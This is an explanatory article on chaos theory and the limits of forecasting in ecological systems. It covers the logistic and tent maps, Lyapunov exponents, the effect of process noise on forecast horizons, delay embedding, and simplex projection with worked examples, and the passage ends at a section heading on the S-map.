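# Chaos, Noise and the Forecasting of Ecological and Social Systems

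## What chaos is and why ecologists disagreed about it

In mathematics, chaos is bounded, irregular behaviour that arises from fixed rules and in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially on average. The rules involve no randomness, so two runs from exactly the same start stay identical, but runs from nearly the same start soon become unrelated. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz described such behaviour in 1963 in a simplified model of fluid motion. The idea reached ecology in the 1970s, chiefly through Robert May, a biologist at Princeton, who found chaos in some of the simplest equations for population growth.

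If an insect population follows a chaotic rule, someone who knows the rule, or can infer it from past counts, can forecast the population a short way ahead but no further. Ecologists have argued since the 1970s over whether real populations are chaotic, and researchers have asked the same about epidemics, markets and wars.

### A simple rule with irregular results

The standard example is the logistic map, a rule for a species that breeds once a season and whose generations do not overlap, as with many insects of temperate countries:

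x(t+1) = r·x(t)·(1 − x(t))

Here x(t) is the size of the population in generation t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and r sets how fast the population multiplies when it is small. The factor (1 − x) represents crowding, since each animal leaves fewer offspring as the habitat fills. The state of a system is the set of numbers that, together with the rule, determines what happens next. For the logistic map, the state is the single number x. Describing the state of a predator and its prey takes at least two numbers, and a species whose young and old behave differently may need one for each age.

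*Simple Mathematical Models with Very Complicated Dynamics* (May, 1976) describes what happens as r rises. Below 1 the population dies out. Between 1 and 3 it settles at a constant level, 1 − 1/r. A small departure from that level is multiplied by 2 − r each generation, so it fades while r is below 3. Above 3 the population overshoots by more each time until it alternates between a high value and a low one (0.80 and 0.51 when r is 3.2). Further increases give a repeating cycle of four values, then eight, then sixteen, with each doubling needing a smaller rise in r than the last. The doublings converge at about 3.57. Beyond that, most values of r give sequences with no visible pattern, though narrow windows of regular cycling remain, such as a three-value cycle that appears at 3.83.

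A system's attractor is the set of states that it settles into and then stays in. For the logistic map, the attractor may be a single point, a few points or, in the chaotic range, many values that the population moves among without ever repeating one. An attractor is bounded, so even a chaotic population stays between a minimum and a maximum.

The case r = 4 shows how quickly a small difference grows. Suppose that the true population is 0.200 and an observer records 0.201.

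| Generation | Start at 0.200 | Start at 0.201 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.642 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.922 | 0.919 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.289 | 0.298 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.837 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.585 | 0.546 | 0.040 |
| 6 | 0.971 | 0.992 | 0.021 |
| 7 | 0.113 | 0.033 | 0.080 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.129 | 0.273 |

After five generations the observer's forecast is still roughly right. After eight it is off by a factor of three.

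The gap does not grow evenly, and between generations 5 and 6 it shrinks. At each step the rule multiplies a small gap by approximately its own slope at the current state, which for the logistic map is r(1 − 2x). With r = 4, the slope at x = 0.2 is 2.4, so a gap of 0.001 becomes about 0.0024. Near x = 0.5 the curve is almost flat, so gaps shrink. The Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average exponential rate at which two nearby trajectories separate (positive) or converge (negative). For a map like this one, it is the mean of the natural logarithm of the slope's absolute value over a long run. With r = 4 it is ln 2, about 0.69, so a small gap doubles each generation on average. Eight doublings of 0.001 make 0.256, close to the 0.273 in the table, although the agreement at any one step is partly luck.

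In his 1994 lecture *Necessity and Chance*, May used the exponent to estimate a rough limit on prediction. If the starting error is ε and the exponent is λ, forecasts become useless after about ln(1/ε)/λ steps. With an error of 0.001 and r = 4, that is ten generations. Measuring the population a thousand times more precisely would add only ten more.

Sequences from this map look random. May recalled that the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann used it, with r = 4, to make random numbers on an early computer. Standard statistical tests cannot distinguish suitably rescaled values from pure noise, but plotting each value against the one before it gives a clean parabola, which is the graph of the map. In *Chaos Meets Data in Population Ecology*, a report of the late 1980s, Ellner offered this plot as the answer to a colleague who had asked how anyone could tell such a series from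 a random one. The method works only with exact counts and a system whose state is a single number, and field ecologists have neither.

### Noise, error and what makes a forecast good

Chaos is only one source of irregular data. Another is process noise, meaning random shocks that change the system itself, as when a hard winter kills half the voles in a valley. A third is observation error, meaning mistakes in measurement, as when traps miss some of the voles. A miscount affects only one entry in the record, while the deaths from a hard winter also affect later generations.

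Most populations stay within a familiar range, so a forecast can look accurate and still be useless. To be useful, it must beat a baseline forecast, a simple rule such as "same as last time" or "the usual value for this season". Forecast skill is how much better a forecast does than a stated baseline on data not used to build it.

### May's models and the first search for chaos

Before the 1970s, population ecologists mostly studied equilibria. They wrote equations, solved for the population at which births balanced deaths, and attributed departures from it to weather or counting errors. But the statistician Patrick Moran, writing on insects in 1950, and the fisheries biologist William Ricker, in 1954, had both found irregular behaviour in calculations with a close relative of the logistic map. According to May, Moran asked a graduate student to investigate, but the student never finished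 the degree and nobody took up the question.

May published a short paper on the subject in *Science* in 1974 and a fuller one the next year. *Biological Populations Obeying Difference Equations* (May, 1975) mainly used the equation of Ricker and Moran, which, unlike the logistic map, can never produce a negative population. As in the logistic map, a stable level gives way to cycles of two, four and eight generations, and then to chaos. May concluded, uncomfortably for field workers, that even in a perfectly predictable world a population regulated by crowding could fluctuate as if at random if it grew fast enough. The 1976 review added that long-term prediction can be impossible even with an exact model.

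In the equation that May used in 1975, however, chaos begins only at very high growth rates, when each animal in a sparse population would leave nearly fifteen descendants in the next generation. Many insects lay far more eggs than that, but few of the young survive.

Michael Hassell, John Lawton and May looked for chaotic populations in 1976. They took 28 populations of seasonally breeding insects, 24 from the wild and four from laboratories, and fitted an equation to each with two parameters, one for growth and one for the strength of crowding. The values of these parameters determine whether the equation produces a stable level, regular cycles or chaos. It produced a stable level for most of the populations and chaos for only one, a laboratory colony of blowflies. The wild population nearest to instability was the Colorado potato beetle, a pest whose relationship with its crop is recent.

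Later studies gave similar results for several years. Ellner listed a 1981 follow-up by Bellows, which found thirteen stable populations and one regular cycle, and a study of 58 laboratory populations of fruit flies, all stable. The mathematical ecologists Roger Nisbet and William Gurney surveyed the evidence in 1982 and judged stability to be the rule, at least for insects.

In 1976, May pointed out a weakness in the method. No wild species lives alone, but a single-species equation reduces the effects of predators, food and disease to a pair of constants. If a predator caused the irregularity, fitting the equation could not reveal it. The finding is therefore evidence against chaos that a single species generates through its own crowding, but it has little bearing on other kinds. Many ecologists nevertheless took it as evidence against chaos in general.

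### Schaffer and Kot reopen the question

William Schaffer and Mark Kot revived the idea in the mid-1980s using a different tool, delay embedding, which represents the unseen full state of a system by several successive values of one measured series. A series of yearly lynx counts, for example, becomes a path through a space whose axes are the count at one date and the counts some time before and after. The method doesn't require hare counts, because the hares' influence is already reflected in the lynx counts.

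A population on a regular cycle traces a closed loop in such a space, and noise only blurs the loop. Schaffer and Kot examined the Canadian lynx, outbreaks of thrips (a small insect), a northern rodent and measles in Baltimore. Earlier workers had read all four as regular cycles with noise on top, but Schaffer and Kot saw shapes that filled at least a surface. They also ran a chaotic version of a standard epidemic model with a seasonal infection rate, and its path closely resembled the path from the real measles cases.

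Ellner remarked that "this looks like chaos to us" would not persuade a sceptic, and contrasted it with Michael Bulmer's 1974 model of the same lynx record. Bulmer had combined a regular cycle, some carry-over from earlier years and random errors, and his model accounted for 86% of the variation. But this did not settle the matter in favour of noise. Another ecologist reanalysed the animals in Bulmer's study with slightly different methods and found a single dominant cycle in only four of the ten species for which Bulmer had claimed one. According to Ellner, the records were so short and rough that researchers who favoured different kinds of model could fit them about equally well.

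### The 1993 review

Hastings, Hom, Ellner and two colleagues (1993) tried to treat the question more rigorously in their review, *Chaos in Ecology: Is Mother Nature a Strange Attractor?* (A strange attractor is one with the intricate, fractal shape typical of chaos.) They began with the definition of chaos. Some ecologists used the word for any irregular fluctuation, and others treated chaos as a kind of randomness. The review defined chaos by sensitivity to starting conditions, calling an attractor chaotic if and only if at least one of its Lyapunov exponents is positive.

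They then extended the test to populations disturbed by random shocks. For example, two copies of a vole population might start a few animals apart and live through the same sequence of good and bad winters. The population is chaotic if the difference between the copies grows on average, and not chaotic if it fades, even if the winters cause large swings in both. Hastings and colleagues called the chaotic kind a "noise amplifier" and the other a "noise muffler". Shocks can even change a system from one kind to the other, as other researchers had shown for some epidemic models.

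Under this definition a population can have both chaos and randomness, so it makes little sense to ask which one it has. Ecologists can instead ask how much of the fluctuation comes from within the population, and whether its internal dynamics amplify or damp disturbances.

The review covered models, records and experiments, and its boldest argument came from models. In equations that treat time as continuous and leave out the seasons, chaos needs at least three variables. Ecological theorists had mostly studied pairs of species, which cannot produce chaos in such equations. Michael Gilpin had found chaos in 1979 in a model of one predator and two competing prey. The review's main example was a food chain that Hastings and Thomas Powell published in 1991, in which a plant grows up to a limit, a herbivore eats the plant and a carnivore eats the herbivore. Once food is abundant enough, adding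 more does not increase how much each consumer eats. Plant and herbivore tend to cycle at a different pace from herbivore and carnivore, and the two cycles interfere without ever synchronizing. Cycles of different lengths ought to be common wherever species eat one another, so Hastings and Powell's reasoning suggested that chaos would be the rule in all but the simplest communities. Hastings and a colleague then derived chaos for food chains in general, under certain conditions on the abundance of the top predator, without relying on one particular set of equations.

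This argument makes chaos plausible but gives weaker support to the claim that it is common. The same review conceded that nobody yet knew whether extra species or age groups make chaos more likely in models that step from generation to generation, and that perhaps nobody ever would. It also described work in which animals moving between two habitat patches turned chaotic dynamics into simple cycles. A model that leaves out movement may therefore produce chaos that movement would suppress in the real landscape.

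Records of actual populations gave a mixed answer. Physicists estimate Lyapunov exponents from a thousand or more measurements, but ecologists often have fifty or fewer, so the reviewers favoured fitting flexible equations to the short series and computing the exponent from the fit. They found serious fault with several other tests. Peter Turchin, one of the five reviewers, had applied the fitting method with a colleague to 14 insect and 22 vertebrate populations and classified only one, the beech aphid, as chaotic. A later analysis reclassified it as stable. Among northern voles and their relatives, however, he classified 15 of 23 series as chaotic. A few false positives are to be expected in any large batch of estimates, but hardly that many in one group of animals. The reviewers concluded that chaos was behind some complicated population changes but not all. Later estimates of the proportion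 of populations that are chaotic have been both higher and lower.

They expected the first unequivocal case to come from experiments, but warned that laboratory populations have their own problems. The feeding schedule can impose its own rhythm, and a colony that lives long enough to show its dynamics also has time to evolve. Nicholson's blowflies, the source of the chaotic result of 1976, probably evolved during their experiment, which ran for more than 700 days. Towards the end, the females laid fewer eggs and the flies tolerated crowding better.

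Hastings and colleagues admitted they had "skirted the answer" to the question in their title. They thought chaos was quite likely but the evidence was incomplete.

Their practical claim did not depend on the answer. If a population fluctuates mainly because of internal factors, and people understand those factors, then its numbers are predictable over short periods and managers can act on the predictions. If outside shocks cause most of the fluctuation, both prediction and management become much harder. This is sound as a rule of thumb, but the reviewers went too far in stating that random systems are unpredictable on any time scale. A vole population that a hard winter has halved will tend to recover, and a forecaster can use that tendency without knowing what next winter will be like. Fluctuations with internal causes also need not be chaotic. A regular cycle between predator and prey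 has internal causes, and it can be forecast much further ahead than chaotic fluctuations can. The reviewers based their claim on reasoning about models and did not compare forecasts of any wild population with a baseline.

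## How noise limits a forecast in chaotic and stable systems

Hastings and colleagues held that populations are much harder to forecast when outside shocks cause most of their fluctuation. One can check this claim in simple models by calculating how fast a forecast loses accuracy with and without shocks.

### The forecast horizon

Suppose that a forecaster knows the rule for a chaotic population exactly but has miscounted the present population by a small amount δ. If the Lyapunov exponent is λ, the forecast will be wrong by about δ·e^(λT) after T generations. Let Δ be the largest error that the forecaster will tolerate. Setting δ·e^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives

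T ≈ (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ)

The forecast horizon is how far ahead a forecast stays better than its baseline, so the baseline's typical error is a natural choice for the tolerance Δ. May's rough limit on prediction is the same formula with Δ set to the whole range of the population. For the logistic map with r = 4, a starting error of 0.001 and a tolerance of 0.1 give a horizon of 6.6 generations. In the previous section's worked example, the gap passed 0.1 between generations 7 and 8.

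More accurate counts extend a forecast surprisingly little, because the horizon depends on the logarithm of the starting error δ. Halving δ adds ln 2/λ to the horizon, however large δ was. In the logistic map with r = 4, where the exponent λ is ln 2, that is one generation. Sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the effort, so an ecologist might need four times as many traps to gain that generation. In a weakly chaotic population with an exponent of 0.1, the same effort would gain about seven generations. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues conclude in *Predictability*, a long physics review, that the exponent basically determines the horizon.

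Angelidis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?*, calculated how numerical precision limits computer forecasts in the same way. Each extra decimal digit in the starting value extends an accurate forecast of the logistic map with r = 4 by about 3.3 steps. Ordinary computer arithmetic carries about 16 digits, so it loses the true sequence after some 50 steps. They also mention a convention that forecasts of chaos fail after two or three Lyapunov times, where one Lyapunov time is 1/λ. By the formula, this convention corresponds to a starting error between 5% and 14% of the tolerated error. Cleaner data allow longer forecasts, so a neural network that forecasts simulated chaos for many Lyapunov times has not necessarily exceeded any limit.

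### Adding random shocks

The formula assumes that nothing disturbs the population after the count. The effect of process noise is easiest to see in a rule even simpler than the logistic map, the tent map:

x(t+1) = 1 − |1 − 2x(t)|

The tent map doubles x when x is below 0.5 and doubles the distance between x and 1 when x is above 0.5. Its slope is +2 on one side and −2 on the other, so a small gap between two trajectories doubles at every step, and the Lyapunov exponent λ is ln 2. The logistic map with r = 4 is the same system on an unevenly stretched scale. Over a long run, the tent map's values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12.

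Now add a random shock in every generation, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of q, and let the forecaster know both the rule and the present state perfectly. One step ahead, the forecast misses only one shock, so the variance of its error is q². By the next step the map has doubled that error, which multiplies its variance by four, and a new shock has arrived, making 5q². A step later the total is 21q². After h steps it is

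q²(1 + 4 + … + 4^(h−1)) = q²(4^h − 1)/3

This first-order calculation ignores the fold at the top of the tent and the ends of the range, so it is accurate only while the error is small. Dividing the mean squared error by 1/12, the variance of the series, gives the share of the variation that the forecast misses, and the rest is the share it explains. When the explained share reaches zero, the forecast is no better than always predicting the long-run average.

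With q = 0.01, the forecast explains 59% of the variance at step five and nothing at step six. With q = 0.1, it explains 88% at step one, 40% at step two and nothing at step three. Allowing for the fold makes the drop to zero a little less abrupt. If the shocks are normally distributed and the forecaster averages over the possible shocks instead of assuming there will be none, then with q = 0.01 the forecast still explains about a quarter of the variance at step six, but less than 1% at step seven.

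For comparison, take a stable series in which each generation keeps a fraction a of its departure from the average and receives a new shock:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

In a stable system, a fraction a^h of today's departure from equilibrium remains after h steps. It accounts for a share a^(2h) of the variance, and the rest comes from future shocks. The system does not amplify errors, but the present state becomes less useful for forecasting as h increases.

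| Steps ahead | Tent map, q = 0.01 | Tent map, q = 0.1 | Stable series, a² = 0.88 | Stable series, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99% | 88% | 88% | 25% |
| 2 | 99% | 40% | 77% | 6% |
| 3 | 97% | 0 | 68% | 2% |
| 4 | 90% | 0 | 60% | under 1% |
| 5 | 59% | 0 | 53% | under 1% |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 46% | under 1% |

One step ahead, forecasts of the noisier tent map and the slowly fading series both explain 88% of the variance, because new shocks make up the other 12%. Two steps later, the tent map forecast is useless, while the forecast of the fading series still explains 68%. The share of noise determines how much skill a forecast has at the first step, and the Lyapunov exponent determines how fast that skill disappears.

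Forecast skill also fades quickly when the Lyapunov exponent is strongly negative. The exponent of the stable series is ln a. For a = 0.5 this is −ln 2, the negative of the tent map's exponent, and hardly any skill remains after the second step. Skill lasts longest when the exponent is close to zero, whether positive or negative.

Process noise also limits the benefit of counting more accurately. In the tent map, random shocks of size q at every step add about as much forecast error as a single starting error of 0.58q. Once the counting error is that small, eliminating it extends the forecast by only half a step.

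### Noise amplifiers and noise mufflers

The two models illustrate the 1993 review's distinction between noise amplifiers and noise mufflers. After four generations, a shock of 0.01 grows to about 0.16 in the tent map, an amplifier, but shrinks to about 0.0006 in the stable series with a = 0.5, a muffler.

Ellner and Turchin (1995), in *Chaos in a Noisy World*, estimated Lyapunov exponents for natural and laboratory populations. The results ranged from strong stability to weak chaos, with a concentration near the border between them. Estimates from short records are uncertain, but if these are right, forecasts for the populations near the border should lose skill slowly.

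A system that muffles shocks can still vary widely. The series with a² = 0.88 muffles each shock so slowly that the shocks accumulate, and its variance is about eight times that of a single shock. *The amplification of environmental noise in population models* reports a similar effect in models that divide a population into life stages, where noise near the threshold of instability sustains oscillations that would otherwise die away. Much of this variation comes from old shocks, whose remaining effects a forecaster can already see in the latest count.

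*Deterministic Noise Amplifiers* (Deissler and Farmer, 1991) describes systems that are stable overall but unstable in places. In these systems, noise too faint to notice can grow to a visible size, and the result is easy to mistake for chaos. Deissler and Farmer proposed telling the two apart in the laboratory by changing the noise level. Irregularity caused by local instability grows in proportion to the noise, at least while the noise is weak, whereas irregularity caused by chaos hardly changes.

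The definition of a muffler compares two copies of a population that go through identical shocks, but forecasters don't know next year's shocks in advance. A negative exponent therefore makes the future fully predictable only to someone who knows the shocks. Boffetta and colleagues illustrate this with what amounts to a ball in a landscape with two valleys, shaken at random. Two balls that receive identical shakes drift together, so the exponent is negative, but they can end up in different valleys if the shakes differ.

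Some researchers prefer to measure how fast copies of a system separate under different random shocks, because this matches the forecaster's situation. In a model of a chemical reaction, the ordinary Lyapunov exponent changed from negative to positive as the noise weakened, but their measure hardly changed. The system became formally chaotic without becoming noticeably harder to forecast.

### Some states are easier to forecast from

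The Lyapunov exponent is a long-run average, but a forecast starts from one particular state. A local Lyapunov exponent is the rate at which small gaps grow or shrink from a given state over a limited number of steps. It is the same nearly everywhere in the tent map, but varies a great deal in the logistic map with r = 4, which has the same long-run exponent. Suppose the count in the logistic map is too high by 0.01. After four generations, the forecast is still within 0.03 if the true starting population is 0.5, where the curve is flat, but it is off by 0.15 if the true starting population is 0.9.

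Boffetta and colleagues measured this spread in Lorenz's model of fluid motion. At the usual settings, the horizon averaged 10.8 time units, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. At a setting where calm stretches alternate with bursts, the average was 8.2 and the standard deviation was 4.4, and some starting points stayed predictable for much longer than the formula predicts.

Because local exponents vary, the average forecast error need not grow exponentially, even in a chaotic system. Kennel, Abarbanel and Sidorowich, in *Prediction Errors and Local Lyapunov Exponents*, compared forecast errors with the local exponents of several simulated systems. Errors typically grew faster at first than the long-run exponent implies, then levelled off as they approached the size of the attractor. In one system there was no clear period of exponential growth between these two phases. The absence of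 exponential error growth is therefore only weak evidence against chaos.

Smith (1992), in *Identification and prediction of low dimensional dynamics*, used this variation to estimate the uncertainty of each forecast as it was made, from how well forecasts from similar states had done. His data were temperature records from a rotating, ring-shaped tank of fluid with one cool wall and one warm one, a laboratory model of the atmosphere. An ecologist whose record contained enough similar years could do the same, issuing confident forecasts in some years and vague ones in others.

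Small differences between populations can also widen or shrink, depending on population size. In *Can noise induce chaos?*, Dennis, Desharnais and colleagues (2003) considered a population that grows smoothly to a ceiling of, say, 100 and then stays there. Below 50, small differences widen, so populations of 10 and 11 will in time become 20 and nearly 22. Above 50, differences shrink. Strong random shocks can keep the population low most of the time, and the average of the local exponents is then positive, although the same population without shocks would settle at its ceiling. They concluded that a positive exponent in a noisy system is not a hallmark of chaos.

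Their example depends on how one measures the gap, though. The average includes the stretching due to growth but not the shocks' direct effect on the gap. In this model a shock multiplies both copies by the same factor, and the smaller copy always grows faster per head, so the ratio between them always moves towards one. The population is therefore a muffler by the identical-shock definition. In some other models noise does turn stable systems into amplifiers, as the 1993 review noted. Local exponents are especially sensitive to such choices, and *Interdisciplinary application of nonlinear time series methods* points out that their values change with the coordinates. An ecologist who wants to know which years are easy to forecast must first decide whether to measure error as a number of animals or as a percentage.

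### What stays predictable past the horizon

Beyond the forecast horizon, the forecaster still knows the attractor. Nobody can predict the tent map's value 50 steps ahead, but it will be between 0 and 1, its average over many generations will be 0.5, and it will fall below 0.1 in about one generation out of ten. For someone managing a pest or a fishery, knowing how often bad years occur may be as useful as knowing when they will occur.

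The horizon also depends on which quantity one wants to forecast. Boffetta and colleagues give the example of a small asteroid that moves chaotically among planets. Because the asteroid pulls very slightly on the planets, the whole system has a positive exponent about as large as the asteroid's own. Astronomers can forecast the planets' motion for a very long time, even though putting that exponent into the formula would give a short horizon. Similarly, the atmosphere has a large exponent because of small, fast convective motions, but forecasts of large weather systems work for about ten days. According to *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem*, the leading exponent may play no role when a system has several time scales and the starting error is not very small. The same may be true of a lake whose total plankton changes slowly while its individual species replace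 one another quickly.

### Are noisy systems harder to forecast?

Better data probably cannot improve a forecast much when a system is both noisy and clearly chaotic. The tent map with q = 0.1 has lost more than half its predictable variation after two steps, and more accurate counts cannot recover it. The same is probably true for a population that recovers from disturbances almost at once. With a = 0.5, three quarters of next year's variation comes from a shock that has not happened yet.

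A chaotic system with little noise is not always easier to forecast than a stable system driven by noise. The tent map with q = 0.01 has almost no noise, while the series with a² = 0.88 is driven entirely by noise. The tent map is easier to forecast for the first five steps, but the noisy series is easier from the sixth, when a forecast explains 46% of its variance and none of the tent map's. A population that recovers slowly, such as one of long-lived animals, can behave like the noisy series.

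Forecast errors can be small even when skill is low. In the series with a = 0.5, skill is nearly gone after two steps, but the population stays close to its average, with a standard deviation only 1.15 times that of a single shock. If the shocks are small, a forecast of the average will be nearly right every year, which may be all that a manager needs. And if the shocks have a cause that people can measure in advance, such as winter snow or sea temperature, forecasters can predict some of the noise.

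Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2024), in *The ecological forecast limit revisited*, simulated a stable population whose growth rate and sustainable level varied by about 3% from generation to generation. They forecast it with the same model that produced the "true" population, so the horizon was as long as it could be. In one forecast, skill ran out at generation 9. Over many starting points, the horizon averaged 16 or 22 generations, depending on the method of averaging. Such a spread is expected in a stable system, because forecast skill fades gradually towards zero and small chance differences determine when it seems to have gone. The horizons were finite even though the model was perfect and the system was not chaotic.

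### Wrong models and changing conditions

Nobody has a perfect model of a wild population. Boffetta and colleagues show that, in a chaotic system, a small error in the model's rule has much the same effect as an error of the same size in the starting state. If a parameter of Lorenz's model is off by 0.001, the forecast soon behaves as if the initial measurement were off by about 0.001. The horizon formula still applies, with δ standing for the larger error. An ecologist whose model is 10% wrong therefore gains little from counting the population to within 1%. Kennel and colleagues noted that models also add new error at every step, although in chaotic systems the growth of old errors usually outweighs it after the first few steps.

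Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues (2025) note in *Temporal horizons in forecasting* that small differences between a model and the real system eventually ruin forecasts of both regular cycles and chaos. Forecasts of cycles fail more slowly, because their sensitivity to the model's parameters grows in proportion to how far ahead they reach, while for chaos it grows exponentially. If a model gets the length of a population cycle wrong by 1%, its forecast will be half a cycle off after 50 cycles, which is 500 years for the lynx's ten-year cycle.

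A wrong model can also mislead a forecaster about the system's behavior beyond the forecast horizon. Small errors in a chaotic rule usually leave the long-run averages almost unchanged, but there are exceptions. Boffetta and colleagues describe a chaotic map that multiplies x by 4 and keeps only the part after the decimal point, then alter it on an interval that covers one twelfth of its range. Nearly every sequence from the altered map still looks chaotic for a while, then enters a small region around 2/3 and settles there permanently. A forecaster who used the original map to predict the altered one would do well at first but would never expect the fluctuations to stop.

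Conditions can also change while the forecaster is still learning the rule. Smith worried about this even in the laboratory, where the room temperature might have drifted between day and night during his 20-hour runs. Ecological records span decades, during which climate, harvesting and habitat all change. In the logistic map, raising r from 3.5 to 3.6 replaces a repeating cycle of four values with chaos, so the cycle a forecaster had learned would no longer apply. Changing conditions also cause errors in forecasts of stable populations. If r falls from 2.5 to 2, the population settles at 0.5 instead of 0.6, and a forecaster who still expects it to return to 0.6 will be wrong by about 0.1 every year, however accurate the counts.

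## Forecasting from past patterns without equations

Nobody has an exact equation for a wild population, so some researchers forecast without equations. They search the record for earlier moments that resemble the present and predict that roughly what happened next then will happen next now. This works if similar states have similar futures for a while, which is true of chaotic systems as well as regular ones. But the forecaster has to find an earlier moment that is similar enough, and judge similarity without measurements of most of the system.

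### Lorenz's search for matching weather

Weather forecasters had long used analogues, past days whose weather maps resembled the current day's. In 1969 Lorenz used them to measure how fast errors grow in the real atmosphere. If two days in different years had nearly the same weather, he could treat one as a slightly faulty measurement of the other and see how quickly the weather diverged over the following days.

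The meteorologist Edward Lorenz took five years of twice-daily maps of the Northern Hemisphere, which gave the heights of three pressure levels at 1,003 points. He compared every pair of maps from different years but about the same season, and found many mediocre matches but no good ones. The differences between the closest pairs doubled in about eight days, and by extrapolation he estimated that very small differences would double in about two and a half. He doubted that a search of all existing upper-air records would find a good match. Huug van den Dool, another meteorologist, later estimated that it would take about 10^30 years to find a match for the whole hemisphere to within measurement error.

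Populations should be easier, if fewer numbers describe their state. Suppose that N past states lie spread over an attractor of dimension D (1 for a curve, 2 for a surface). As a fraction of the attractor's width, the distance from the present state to the nearest past one is then roughly N^(−1/D). Halving that distance takes a record twice as long when D is 1, eight times as long when D is 3 and about a thousand times as long when D is 10. Putting the distance into the horizon formula as the starting error gives

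T ≈ ln N / (λD)

For the logistic map with r = 4, a record of 500 exact counts allows forecasts about nine generations ahead. For a population with the same Lyapunov exponent but a three-dimensional attractor, a record of that length would allow forecasts only three generations ahead.

### Delay embedding and what Takens proved

Most ecological records cover one species out of the many that affect one another. Delay embedding, which Schaffer and Kot applied to the lynx, makes up for the missing species with past values of the recorded one. An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose that hares double in number each year, minus the ones that lynx eat, and that each lynx eats one hare:

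hares(t+1) = 2·hares(t) − lynx(t)

If a hare population doubles each year and each lynx then eats one hare, growth from 100 hares to 150 means there were 50 lynx. An ecologist who knew this rule could work out the numbers of both species from two successive hare counts. If fixed rules govern both species, those two counts also determine all later ones. With a long enough record, the ecologist could therefore forecast hares without counting lynx or knowing either rule, by finding similar pairs of past hare counts and seeing what followed.

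Floris Takens, a Dutch mathematician, proved in 1981 that this works very generally. Suppose a system follows fixed, smooth rules and has an attractor of dimension D, and each pattern consists of E successive values of one measured quantity. E is called the embedding dimension. If E is at least 2D + 1, then for almost any choice of quantity, each state on the attractor has its own pattern, and the match between states and patterns is smooth in both directions. The pattern therefore determines the system's future. The path that the patterns trace also has the same dimension and Lyapunov exponents as the original. Other mathematicians later extended the theorem to fractal attractors. Smaller values of E often work too, as with the hares.

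The theorem assumes exact measurements, no process noise and rules that never change, and it does not specify how long the record must be. If each hare count has a standard error of 10, the inferred number of lynx, 2 × 100 − 150 = 50, has a standard error of about 22. The hare counts still depend on the lynx, but counting errors hide most of the effect. Using more past values helps to average out the errors, but longer patterns lie further apart, so close matches become rarer. If random shocks affect the hares, past counts cannot determine next year's count, however many are used.

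Lengthening the record or reducing counting error also has limited benefit without the other. With fifty exact counts and a two-dimensional attractor, the nearest past state is typically about 14% of the attractor's width away. If the counts are wrong by that much, a longer record helps little unless the counts also become more accurate.

### Simplex projection by hand

Farmer and Sidorowich (1987), in *Predicting Chaotic Time Series*, combined delay embedding with the search for analogues. They turned a series into patterns, then approximated the system's rule separately in each neighbourhood of similar patterns. They tested this on a standard chaotic equation with a time delay and on measurements from two laboratory fluids, and estimated how the error should grow. The simplest version copies what followed the nearest pattern. Fitting a straight-line relation to several neighbours does better.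 With exact data, the error from copying is proportional to the distance to the neighbour, while the error from the fitted line is proportional to the square of that distance, which roughly doubles the forecast horizon.

George Sugihara and Robert May brought the approach to ecology in 1990 with simplex projection, which forecasts by averaging what followed the most similar past patterns. The forecaster supplies a time series, an embedding dimension E and the number of steps ahead to forecast, h. The version now in common use works as follows.

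1. For each time t, form the pattern of the latest value and the E − 1 values before it.
2. Measure the ordinary straight-line distance from the present pattern to every earlier pattern whose outcome h steps later is on record.
3. Keep the E + 1 nearest. This is the smallest number of points that can surround another point in E dimensions. In a plane they form a triangle, and "simplex" is the general name for such a shape.
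4. Give each neighbour the weight exp(−d/d₁), where d is its distance and d₁ is the distance of the nearest one.
5. Average the neighbours' outcomes using these weights.

Here are thirteen invented annual counts of an insect:

40, 91, 30, 81, 60, 92, 29, 79, 63, 88, 39, 90, 33

With E = 2, the present pattern is the latest count and the one before it, (33, 90). Its three nearest neighbours are the patterns ending in years 3, 7 and 11.

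| Pattern ending in | Latest count, previous count | Distance from (33, 90) | Share of weight | Next year's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 30, 91 | 3.2 | 49% | 81 |
| Year 7 | 29, 92 | 4.5 | 33% | 79 |
| Year 11 | 39, 88 | 6.3 | 18% | 90 |

The weighted average is 82. The counts are rounded values from the logistic map with r = 3.8, on a scale of 0 to 100, so the true next count is known to be 84. Forecasting no change would have given 33, and forecasting the average of the record would have given 63. To forecast two years ahead, the ecologist averages what followed the same three patterns after two years (60, 63 and 33) and gets 56, against a true value of 52. The error is about 4, up from about 2 for the one-year forecast.

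### The 1990 test on simulated chaos, measles, chickenpox and plankton

Sugihara and May wanted to use such forecasts to tell chaos from noise. They reasoned that forecasts of a chaotic series should be accurate at first and get worse with each step ahead, while forecasts of a regular cycle with counting errors should be about equally accurate however many steps ahead they are made. They measured accuracy by the correlation between forecasts and outcomes.

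Sugihara and May took the differences between successive values in a series of 1,000 values from the tent map, and used the first half as a library of patterns for forecasting the second half. The correlation between forecast and actual values was close to 1 for the first few steps ahead and had almost vanished by about ten steps. This agrees with the horizon formula, which gives nine steps for 500 exact values on a one-dimensional attractor. They then added random errors to a sine wave. Its forecasts were less accurate than the tent map's for the first few steps, but they did not get worse further ahead.

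Sugihara and May used real data on monthly cases of measles and chickenpox in New York City from 1928 onwards, and weekly counts of diatoms, a group of tiny marine algae, from a San Diego pier between 1920 and 1939. They ended the measles series in 1963, when vaccination began to change the epidemics. Forecasts of measles became less accurate as they reached further ahead, and a linear model of the same series did worse. Chickenpox behaved like the noisy sine wave, with accuracy hardly changing as forecasts reached further ahead and a linear model doing equally well. Sugihara and May concluded that measles was chaotic and that chickenpox was a yearly cycle with noise on top. The diatom results resembled those for measles, and they judged the diatom series chaotic too, with considerable noise.

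The forecasts were tested on data that had not been used to build the library, so their accuracy is good evidence that past patterns help with forecasting. The diagnosis of chaos is less certain, because some purely random series, such as the slowly fading one in the previous section, also become harder to predict with each step ahead.

### The S-map

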